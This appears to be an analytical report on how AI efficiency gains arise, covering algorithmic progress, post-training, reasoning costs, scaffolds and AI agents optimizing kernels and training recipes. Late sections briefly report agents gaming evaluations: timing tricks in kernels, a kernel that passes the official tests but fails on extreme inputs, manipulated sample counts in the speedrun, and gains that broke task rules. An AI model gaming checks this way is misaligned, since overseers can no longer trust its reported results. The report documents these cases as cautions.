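Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. Seven years later, nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100 chips, for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, or by half every nine months.

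Byrnes suggests that the reduction could break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better core learning methods | 5× |
| Better code for the particular chips and setup | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

The software factors multiply to 100, or a little over 1.9-fold a year. It makes sense that data has the largest share, since GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat uses a carefully selected set of educational pages. In the experiment with seven years of recipes and data, the gains from data were also larger than those from methods.

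However, Byrnes chose these factors to see whether his account could fit the total, and he did not measure them separately. A commenter doubted that better code could have given as much as a tenfold gain, because GPT-2 ran on Google chips that typically get much closer to their rated speed than newer Nvidia chips do. Byrnes's revised figure is lower but still a guess. Training nanochat on GPT-2's kind of data could give a better estimate. The comparison also doesn't cover frontier models, where scale-dependent gains should be much larger.

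### Which gains would continue if hardware stood still

Researchers can sometimes use little compute to discover an invention whose value grows with compute. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, divides inventions by whether they show any benefit in small models. Compute-independent inventions help small models, and the benefit continues or grows in larger ones. Compute-dependent inventions help little, or even do harm, until the model is large. Multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a model needs when it handles text, is compute-dependent. Small models were not short of memory, so the technique became valuable only as models grew.

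Josephson's team tested several inventions on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three compute-independent inventions together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. The team estimated from published work that compute-dependent inventions could give gains of 10-fold to 50-fold or more at large scale, and that they accounted for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

However, nearly all of that comes from the Transformer and designs based on it, and the Transformer does not fit the category well. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was already 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in under a minute. That makes it compute-independent by Josephson's own definition. A laboratory with very little hardware could have discovered that it was better, though not how much better it would become.

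DeepSeek-V3 is Josephson's main example of progress with limited hardware. US export controls kept DeepSeek from buying the best chips, and V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. Josephson credits V3's mixture-of-experts design, its memory-saving attention and its use of less precise numbers, and he says that the most important of these work best at scale. The comparison shows that a laboratory can find and use such techniques with far fewer chips than its rivals have, but not how much each technique contributed, because the two companies also used different data.

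If the world stopped adding chips, laboratories would lose the part of the gain that came from larger training runs, except what they could recover by moving chips from experiments to training. Forethought also sees a reason why progress on a fixed stock of chips could be faster than the past suggests. Today's largest runs use hundreds of millions of times more compute than the 10^18 FLOP in its calculation, and there may be inventions that are useful only at that size and that researchers have barely begun to look for.

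Gains from data depend less directly on larger training runs. Laboratories could keep hiring experts, building practice tasks and using existing chips to generate synthetic text. Careful selection from the web has a limit, though, because almost all the collections in the 2019-to-2025 experiment came from the same web archive. Distillation could make today's abilities cheaper, but those savings would eventually run out without a better large model to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow rapid AI progress but not prevent it.

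If a few large ideas produced most of the gains, past progress is a poor guide to future progress. Commenters under *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* drew opposite conclusions from the same result. One thought that software improving by itself would disappoint, because all but two inventions had given small gains. Another asked what a third large invention might do.

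## How much un-hobbling adds to a model already trained

Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their totals leave out almost everything developers do to a model after its main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques for improving a model after that run. Most of them cost very little compared with training a new model. Some, however, use much more computing power for each answer, which limits how much they can add when the supply of chips is fixed.

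### How the main techniques work

A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question by writing more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. Training on human examples and ratings makes it more likely to answer. People first write good responses to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then compare several of the model's responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones they will prefer. Finally, the original model writes many more responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, these steps took about 0.3% as much compute as the main training run.

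Step-by-step reasoning works because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If it has to give the answer to a long calculation immediately, it can do very little computation first. Writing out the steps spreads the work over many tokens, and the model can read its earlier results in its own text. In the original method, a user put a few worked examples in the prompt and the model copied their format. This required no further training, but the reasoning in those examples was up to ten times as long as the answers.

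Reinforcement learning on checkable problems trains the model to reason well without anyone having to write out the right reasoning. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the sequences of tokens that led to correct results more likely. If checking a calculation or abandoning a failed approach leads to more correct answers, the model will do it more often. OpenAI used this kind of training for o1, its first reasoning model.

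To use a tool, a model writes a command in an agreed format. The program around it runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. Developers can teach a model to do this with little data. OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web, on about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a browser. This training took about 0.01% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

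In the simplest scaffolds, the model repeatedly takes an action and reads the result. Triframe, a scaffold from METR, has one copy of the model suggest a strategy before each action, other copies propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated proposal. Other scaffolds have the model write many complete solutions and then choose one, either by a vote or with a verifier, a model trained to estimate whether a solution is correct.

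Longer context lets a model work with documents that were not in its training data. GPT-3 could take about 2,000 tokens of input, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take more than a million. With a dictionary and a grammar in its input, Gemini could learn a language that hardly appears on the internet, according to Situational Awareness. Long inputs are expensive to run because the chips have to keep them in memory while the model writes. A cheaper alternative is to store documents in a database and give the model only the passages most similar to the text it is working on. One such system increased running costs by less than 10%.

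### Measuring the gain in training compute

A calculator and a better prompt improve different abilities, so comparing them requires a common unit. Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP gets a certain score on a test, and the same model gets a higher score with the improvement. C′ is the amount of training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score. Then:

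compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

This is the efficiency gain of a single technique on a single test.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than their own experiments, mostly looking for cases where a small model with an improvement did better than a larger model without it. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-weight model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the gain was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

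Where the papers contained no such pair, the researchers sometimes assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. In one experiment, people checked every step of the solutions used to train a verifier, instead of only the final answers. This raised the score on mathematics problems by 8 percentage points. Increasing training compute about 200-fold had raised it by 20 points, so the compute-equivalent gain was 200^(8/20), or about eightfold.

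| Technique | Gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step prompting | About 9× on some tests, less on others | None | Up to 10× |
| Search scaffold (LATS) | Over 10× on coding | None | About 80× |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26× on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
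| Training on human ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900× on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

In its summary of the study, Epoch AI puts the typical gain at between fivefold and 30-fold on relevant tests. That gain may not carry over to other tests. Extra training compute tends to help with almost everything, whereas giving a model a calculator helps only with sums. The people who invent a technique also choose the tests on which they report it, and they may choose ones that make it look good.

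Very large gains can also be misleading, because if extra compute barely improves an ordinary model's score, C′ becomes enormous even for a modest improvement. Google's Minerva was a language model trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. When it also chose its answers by majority vote, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Davidson and colleagues consider some of their estimates for Minerva implausibly high.

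Readers also can't simply multiply the gains in the table to get the techniques' combined effect, because the study does not establish how the gains combine. It also does not establish how they change as models grow. Step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from it in a newer set of models.

### The figures behind Aschenbrenner's argument

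In 2024, Aschenbrenner used the fivefold to 30-fold range to argue that un-hobbling had contributed roughly as much as bigger computers. He also cited METR's tests of agents built on GPT-4, whose success rate rose from 5% to nearly 40% with the same base model. Both figures match their sources, but METR's report attributes only a small part of the increase to scaffolds.

METR (2024) tested versions of a model on 195 tasks, including building a simple web server, repairing faulty computers and answering difficult science questions. The base model, with no post-training, succeeded on 5%, give or take 2 points. OpenAI's version from June 2023 succeeded on 30%, give or take 6, with the same basic scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a reward model to choose among eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the success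 rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from OpenAI's post-training. That gain was about as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that post-training can add as much as a new generation of model. The base model's 5% may be too low, though, because METR spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for it. METR also chose some of the tasks because an agent using a newer version of GPT-4 could solve them, which probably exaggerated the differences. But METR had limited access to the model and left many obvious techniques untried, so better scaffolds might have added more.

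Some of Aschenbrenner's other examples look less impressive once the compute needed to run them is included. He noted that GPT-3.5 with a scaffold could beat GPT-4 on a set of coding problems. Davidson and colleagues examined one such scaffold, LATS, which searches through many possible solutions and tests them. GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, but LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem as asking GPT-3.5 once.

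He also reported that people liked a small model trained on human ratings as much as a model more than 100 times its size without that training. This is a real gain in usefulness, but it is hard to compare with a gain in ability because the training aimed specifically to increase human approval, and many other language tests showed little or no improvement.

### What reasoning training added

Reasoning models arrived a few months after Aschenbrenner's essay and provided a much better test of his prediction. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute for one company's ordinary models. They then found how much compute the curve implied for a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the training compute of the ordinary model it was probably based on.

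For o1 and GPT-4o, this gave a gain of about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across three tests of science and mathematics, the gains ranged from nothing to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. Anthropic's models gave similar results. Yet the reasoning models had probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

Reasoning also improved a broader range of tasks than most earlier techniques. Only about 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed almost no improvement, including one on guessing where someone took a photograph. Creative writing also improved very little. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most when a program can check the answer, because such tasks are easier to train on. Most AI tests have checkable answers, so the 10% figure probably understates how often reasoning fails to help with ordinary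 work.

The estimates depend on guesses about which models are related. Ho and Berg assumed that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, Ho and Berg's estimate of the gain from reasoning includes those improvements.

Progress since then is consistent with a large effect. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, but Epoch AI found that the best score among models without reasoning has risen only 6 points a year. This comparison overstates the effect of reasoning, because the leading laboratories put most of their effort into reasoning models during that time.

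### Who pays for longer answers

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that most of the benefit of reasoning training comes from longer answers, so developers must pay for that benefit again each time someone uses the model. His analysis uses the same two Claude models as Ho and Berg's, and much of the same data.

Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote. The scores rose by nearly the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled, so they formed nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably the model it was trained from, was slightly below this line. The vertical gap is the improvement from training when answers are the same length, and the rest of the improvement came from writing longer answers.

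On a set of hard school mathematics problems, the total improvement was 34 percentage points. Training contributed 6 points with answer length held fixed, and the other 28 came from answers up to 30 times as long. Longer answers accounted for 63% of the improvement on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock mathematics competition.

Ho and Berg split the gain about equally between training and longer thinking. They treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking switched off as the result of training alone. But even in that mode it wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Ord counts the benefit of those extra tokens as part of the gain from length. His division is better for estimating how much the gain adds to the cost of running the model. It does not mean that training was unimportant, since an ordinary model given 30 times as many tokens might not have used them well.

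An example with round numbers shows how a saving in training can become a cost in use. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, and the model has 100 billion active weights. A 500-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP. The laboratory wants the improvement that ten times as much training compute would bring, and it can get it in two ways:

- It can train a new model with 10^27 FLOP. If model size and training text grow equally, the new model has about 3.2 times as many active weights, and a 500-token answer takes 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP.
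- It can add reasoning training to the old model at almost no cost. The answers become 30 times as long and take 3 × 10^15 FLOP each.

Reasoning saves 9 × 10^26 FLOP in training but uses about 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP more for each answer, so the extra compute cancels out the saving after roughly 335 billion answers. A company that serves a billion answers a day would reach that point in about 11 months.

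Both changes immediately reduce the number of answers a fixed stock of chips can produce. A cluster that averages 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second, like the one in the earlier example of running copies, could produce 580,000 short answers a second with the original model, about 180,000 with the larger model, but only 19,000 answers with the reasoning model. However, a laboratory can reserve long reasoning for problems that short answers cannot solve, whereas a larger model uses more computation for every answer.

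Ord also doubts that reinforcement learning can keep producing gains for little additional compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much thinking. He bases this mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

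Such large increases were feasible at first because reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of training compute. By July 2025, xAI's own chart suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its main training run. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

### Getting the same result with fewer tokens

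Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts Ord's point that reasoning gains come largely from longer answers, but argues that later models need far fewer tokens for the same result. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same.

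Better training is part of the explanation. Anthropic, for example, made the reasoning of its Claude models much shorter between versions 3.7 and 4. Developers can also distil a large model's long reasoning into a smaller model, which may still write a lot but needs less computation for each token.

Cost on FrontierMath fell less than token use did, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that cost fell about threefold over eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Its rough estimate for AI tasks in general is five- to tenfold a year. At fivefold a year, the 30-fold increase in Ord's example would disappear in a little over two years. These prices also reflect cheaper hardware, so software alone would take longer to recover that much capacity on a fixed set of chips.

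Epoch AI concedes that small distilled models seem more brittle, and that their test scores may overstate their abilities. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents. The hardest tasks a new model can do will also often require long answers at first, and a laboratory that wants to work at the frontier will have to pay for them.

The 10,000-fold estimate has weaker support than Ord's argument about length, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and each chart had only a few points. Epoch AI also cites an experiment in which each tenfold increase in compute raised scores more than twice as much with a better reinforcement learning method as with a common older one. The experiment was much smaller than o1's training, but it suggests that the poor return Ord measured may be partly due to an early, inefficient method.

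### Changing the scaffold or the token budget

Experiments that keep the model the same can separate the effects of scaffolds and thinking time from improvements in the model itself. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the coding programs Anthropic and OpenAI developed for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same time horizon with Claude Code as with ReAct, a simple loop. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did slightly worse with Codex than with Triframe, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

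Claude Code and Codex might do better with a person present, since most people use them that way. GPT-5 with Codex ended many runs by writing a report that offered further help, though there was no user to read it. Still, the result agrees with METR's experience in 2024, when months of work on scaffolds added little to a model that already had good post-training.

Scaffolds can make a much larger difference to how many tokens a model uses than to how many tasks it solves. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two recent models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 coding tasks with three open scaffolds. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A laboratory that had been using the most wasteful scaffold could therefore get far more work out of its existing chips by switching,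 even though the model would be no more capable.

A larger token budget, unlike a new scaffold, can substantially increase what an agent achieves. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens per task improved several leading models' performance on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. In hacking tests, 8% of the tasks could be solved only with ten million tokens or more. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete 80% of the time from about two hours to 14.

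AISI used simple methods to get these results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that when an agent's record of its work became too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. The agent could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, improving its last answer or trying a different approach each time. Few real jobs allow so many tries, so the gains in ordinary use may be smaller.

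Extra tokens brought diminishing returns. In AISI's earlier hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

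Even so, many published test scores probably understate what current models can do. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a blog post by joelbkr, describes a test that gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to produce better results. Getting an agent to keep working would be un-hobbling in Aschenbrenner's original sense, but it would also occupy the chips for longer.

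A fairer measure would include that cost. METR (2026) proposed one in July, the expenditure horizon, which is the amount of money at which people and AI agents make equal progress on a task. It compares what people and agents achieve for the same spending, so a scaffold that improves a score by using 80 times as much compute is judged against what people achieve with that larger budget.

### Aschenbrenner's list in late 2026

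In 2024, Aschenbrenner listed several ways models were still hobbled. They mostly answered without thinking first, could not use a computer, had no long-term memory, knew little about their users and could do only short tasks. Developers have since made progress on all of these, but not always by making better use of abilities that GPT-4 already had.

Having a model reason before it answers is the clearest success. Step-by-step prompting showed that base models could already reason to some extent, and reinforcement learning then made that reasoning much more reliable. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training mostly draws out abilities a base model already has, and compares this to a Formula One team improving its car during a season. The article quotes Dario Amodei as saying that post-training produced most of the improvements in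 Claude 3.7 and the version before it.

Long tasks fit this account less well. In 2024, METR found that its GPT-4 agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, which suggests that they lacked more than time to think. AISI found that the latest models were still improving beyond 100 million tokens. The comparison is not exact, because METR chose tasks that an efficient agent could finish with far fewer tokens. But AISI also found that newer models gain more than older ones from the same increase in budget. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they could not do before, however long they thought. This suggests that much of the ability to work for a long time came from new training.

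By 2026, this ability was appearing in real software projects. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex program between April 2025 and June 2026. Based on estimates by three AI models, a small but growing share of contributors' working days produced changes that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. People directed the work, so the study measures what people and agents achieve together. On MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

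Aschenbrenner was right that models would learn to use far more thinking time, but he greatly underestimated how many tokens it would take. At his rate of 100 tokens a minute, an hour of human work corresponds to 6,000 tokens. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task in software or hacking. Its totals include text that agents read as well as write, and reading takes less compute per token, so the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens. Even so, using the thinking time he described as an overhang takes much more of the existing hardware than his figures implied.

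Computer use has also required both scaffolds and training. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could look at screenshots, move the cursor and type. The program that sends the screenshots and carries out the clicks is a scaffold. The model also has to recognise buttons and recover from mistakes, which developers train it to do.

Developers have made less fundamental progress on memory than on a model's other limits. ChatGPT can now draw on a user's past conversations, and coding agents keep notes and summaries of their work. These methods make a model more useful and more personal without changing its weights. They do not let it learn from a month in a job as a new employee would, because it has to reread what it needs each time it works, and anything missing from the notes is lost.

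## Whether AI can find efficiency gains itself

If AI can find efficiency gains without people, a laboratory could use some of its chips to make the rest more useful. AI agents are good at finding these gains when a program can score each attempt within minutes, but much worse when someone first has to decide what is worth trying.

### Faster code for the same chips

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. Its author decides how to divide the arithmetic among the chip's many processing units and when to fetch numbers from memory. Poor choices leave parts of the chip idle. New chips have new features, and writing kernels that use them takes time.

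Writing fast kernels suits AI agents because a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and measure how long it takes. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system at Amazon that wrote kernels for 235 problems taken from real AI models. It started each problem with a plain definition of the operation and no example kernels. One copy of Claude Opus 5.5 read an archive of the correct kernels so far, picked one to improve and suggested a direction. Other copies wrote new versions and timed them on an Nvidia B200 chip. Programs outside the model checked the answers, and the archive kept every correct version, including slow ones.

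Slow kernels can turn out to be useful. On one problem, a kernel was running 9.7 times as fast as the reference version when the controller suggested rewriting its attention step, which relates tokens to one another, for the B200's newest circuits. The first rewrite was only 1.5 times as fast as the reference. The next agent found that data was overflowing the chip's fastest memory, and got the rewrite to 7.1 times. A third agent moved the new attention step into the best kernel so far and reached 14 times. The search eventually reached 27 times.

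In November 2026, the system's kernels averaged 4.40 times the speed of Nvidia's reference versions across the 209 problems with public rankings. Half were at least 3.78 times as fast, and two were slower. The speedup depends heavily on the reference. On Amazon's own chips, almost the same set of kernels was 11.2 times as fast as those from torch.compile, a standard tool that generates kernels automatically. Amazon's chips were running at a higher clock speed, and torch.compile is slower than Nvidia's reference.

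Nvidia also estimates how fast a perfect kernel would be. For two of the three groups of problems, the limit is about 10 times the reference speed. The system reached 4.0 and 3.6 times, so those groups can improve by at most another factor of 2.5 to 2.8, which fits the view that code optimization has a ceiling. The first 2% of the kernels the system tested produced 81% of the total improvement.

More than a thousand agents worked at once, but removing delays helped more than adding agents. Early on, agents queued for chips that were busy only 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a chip while still preparing its code. A separate group of agents fixed this and several other delays, with people approving the changes, and the number of kernels tested per hour rose 3.6-fold. In another test, the AI controller beat a conventional search program on 35 of 38 problems, but only because it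 made 2.4 times as many correct attempts in the same time. When both made the same number of attempts, the controller did better on 15 problems and worse on 23. Its choices about what to try next therefore seem to have added little.

Human advice did not help much either. Agents required to consult reference material did about as well as they did without it. In *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, Ian Barber (2026) describes how expert advice hurt the performance of agents that the company Together uses to speed up the software that runs AI models. Giving them a library of expert knowledge reduced the speedup they achieved in a fixed time by 25% to 31%. Strategies written by experts also worked less well than a one-sentence instruction to make the model run as fast as possible.

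The agents also found ways to score well without doing the work properly. Some of Amazon's kernels ran a short timing test on first use to choose among several variants, a practice the team later banned as cheating. On one problem, the fastest kernel passed every official test but failed on extreme inputs, and its replacement ran at less than a third of the speed. Qu and colleagues caught these cases with extra tests, though passing tests does not prove that a kernel is correct for all inputs. Reading the code would have been impractical, since a typical kernel was about 7,000 lines long.

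### From a faster part to a faster whole

A kernel that is 4.4 times as fast does not make an AI model 4.4 times as fast. If a part takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a kernel takes up 20% of the running time and is made 4.4 times as fast, the whole system becomes 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/4.4), or about 1.18, times as fast. Even an infinitely fast kernel would make the system only 1.25 times as fast. To double the system's speed, kernels 4.4 times as fast would have to replace parts that take up nearly two thirds of the running time.

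Tests on complete models show the same pattern. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used agents to optimize the 250 problems of KernelBench, which range from single operations to whole models. The agents sped up 36 of the 100 single operations by more than 3%, with an average speedup of 2.54-fold on those 36, but only 11 of the 50 whole models, with an average of 1.37-fold on those 11. If the remaining problems stayed as they were, the averages over all problems would be 1.40-fold for single operations and 1.07-fold for whole models. AutoProfiler, the system in *Less is more* (2026), did better, averaging 1.70-fold over the collection and 1.35-fold on its hardest level.

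Companies that serve AI models also start from better code than these benchmarks do. Qu and colleagues expect smaller gains from their kernels in a real serving system, because such systems already use tuned kernels. In Epoch AI's tests of Kimi K2.5, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed, so the arithmetic could not run four times faster on the same chips.

Google has reported savings in systems it already uses. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an agent that works much like Amazon's. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round of prompts. The agent found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up a kernel used in training Gemini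 by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

These gains are more convincing than benchmark scores because Google's engineers had already spent years optimizing the same systems, but they are small compared with overall software progress. If software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the low end of the central estimates, a 1% saving equals about four days of progress. The larger benefit may be the engineers' time AlphaEvolve saved, since it cut the work of optimizing a kernel from months to days.

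### Training a small model in fewer steps

Better training methods could help more than faster kernels, because they reduce the amount of arithmetic instead of only speeding it up. People often look for them in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Muon, the rule for adjusting weights that one commenter credited with a twofold gain, came out of this contest, and developers have used it in much larger models such as Kimi K2.

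Until recently, AI agents were poor at finding efficiency gains. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that leading models struggled to reproduce known improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun contest, even with detailed hints. By May 2026, agents were setting records in the contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Their best recipe reached the target in 2,930 steps, only 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

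Prime Intellect, which trains open AI models, then ran a larger and stricter experiment. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs by agents based on 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. It started with a recipe that needed 3,290 steps to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of error. By then, people had claimed a record of 2,600 steps. The agents knew that a better recipe existed but not what it was. They could change how the training program adjusts the weights, but not the model itself or its training text.

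Luck was a serious problem because the same recipe gives slightly different results each time. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starting points, and the average result had to beat the target by a small margin. A recipe no better than the target had about one chance in a thousand of passing. Prime Intellect added such rules after earlier agents manipulated the number of samples to pass the test.

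Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the results for every model. The five best were:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap to human record closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
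| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |

Fable 5 leads partly because it ran longer. After one day it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the 54 steps that typically separated two runs of the same model at that point. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so the results in the table also reflect good luck.

Fable 5 reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, an efficiency gain of about 1.2-fold. The 81.7% figure is much higher because it compares this reduction with the human record's, which was itself a gain of only about 1.27-fold. The same 17% saving in steps would still be valuable in a large training run. Applied to DeepSeek-V3's final run of 2.8 million chip-hours, it would have saved about 480,000 chip-hours, while Fable 5's experiments took about 1,700. But Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that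 these methods would work at that scale. The contest also counts steps, not time, so a method isn't penalized for doing more arithmetic in each step.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients of the best recipes all resembled published ones. Even without internet access, the models could draw on what they had learned in training, and some had learned from newer papers than others. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the agents worked out themselves and how much they remembered.

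The models differed greatly in how well they tested ideas. Nearly all of them proposed similar changes, but weaker ones dropped an idea after a single unlucky run or a bug in their own code. Errors in its own code twice led Grok 4.5 to abandon a change that worked elsewhere. The best models retested borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. This skill is useful to a laboratory that wants more from its chips, even if all the ideas are old.

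Agents have done less well in other tests. Prime Intellect cites a test by the company Intology in which agents had 2.7 days on eight H100 chips and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. AI laboratories include smaller tests in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports a nanoGPT test with one H100 for less than a day, while Anthropic has its models speed up the training of a small model on ordinary processors. Such tests give an agent little time for the retesting that helped Fable 5.

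### Choosing which experiments to run

In the speedrun, an agent has to think of a change, write the code and interpret the results, so a low score could come from bad programming. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) is designed to isolate the ability to choose and interpret experiments. The AI under test decides what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries it out. The eight problems resemble research at leading laboratories, and each has a budget of up to 40 H100 hours. Twenty-four human experts also took part, and the best human attempt on each problem set the standard.

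The score is a compute multiplier, so a researcher who matches the expert's result with half the experimental computing scores two. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt. On these problems, the expert would need about 2.3 times as many chips to get the results a laboratory could expect from letting Opus 5.5 choose its experiments.

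The trend is harder to interpret because it depends on the measure. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled at a steady rate, about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if results improve only slowly toward the end of a run, because a slightly better result would then be equivalent to using much more compute. TasteVal also gives models the problems in advance, so it does not test whether they can find good problems to work on.

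### Inventing a new method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a more direct test of invention. Agents tried to develop a new post-training method that would match a recent human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses a model's own earlier mistakes to teach it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

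GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. In a longer report with the same title, Owen (2026) credits Fable 5 with only 2%.

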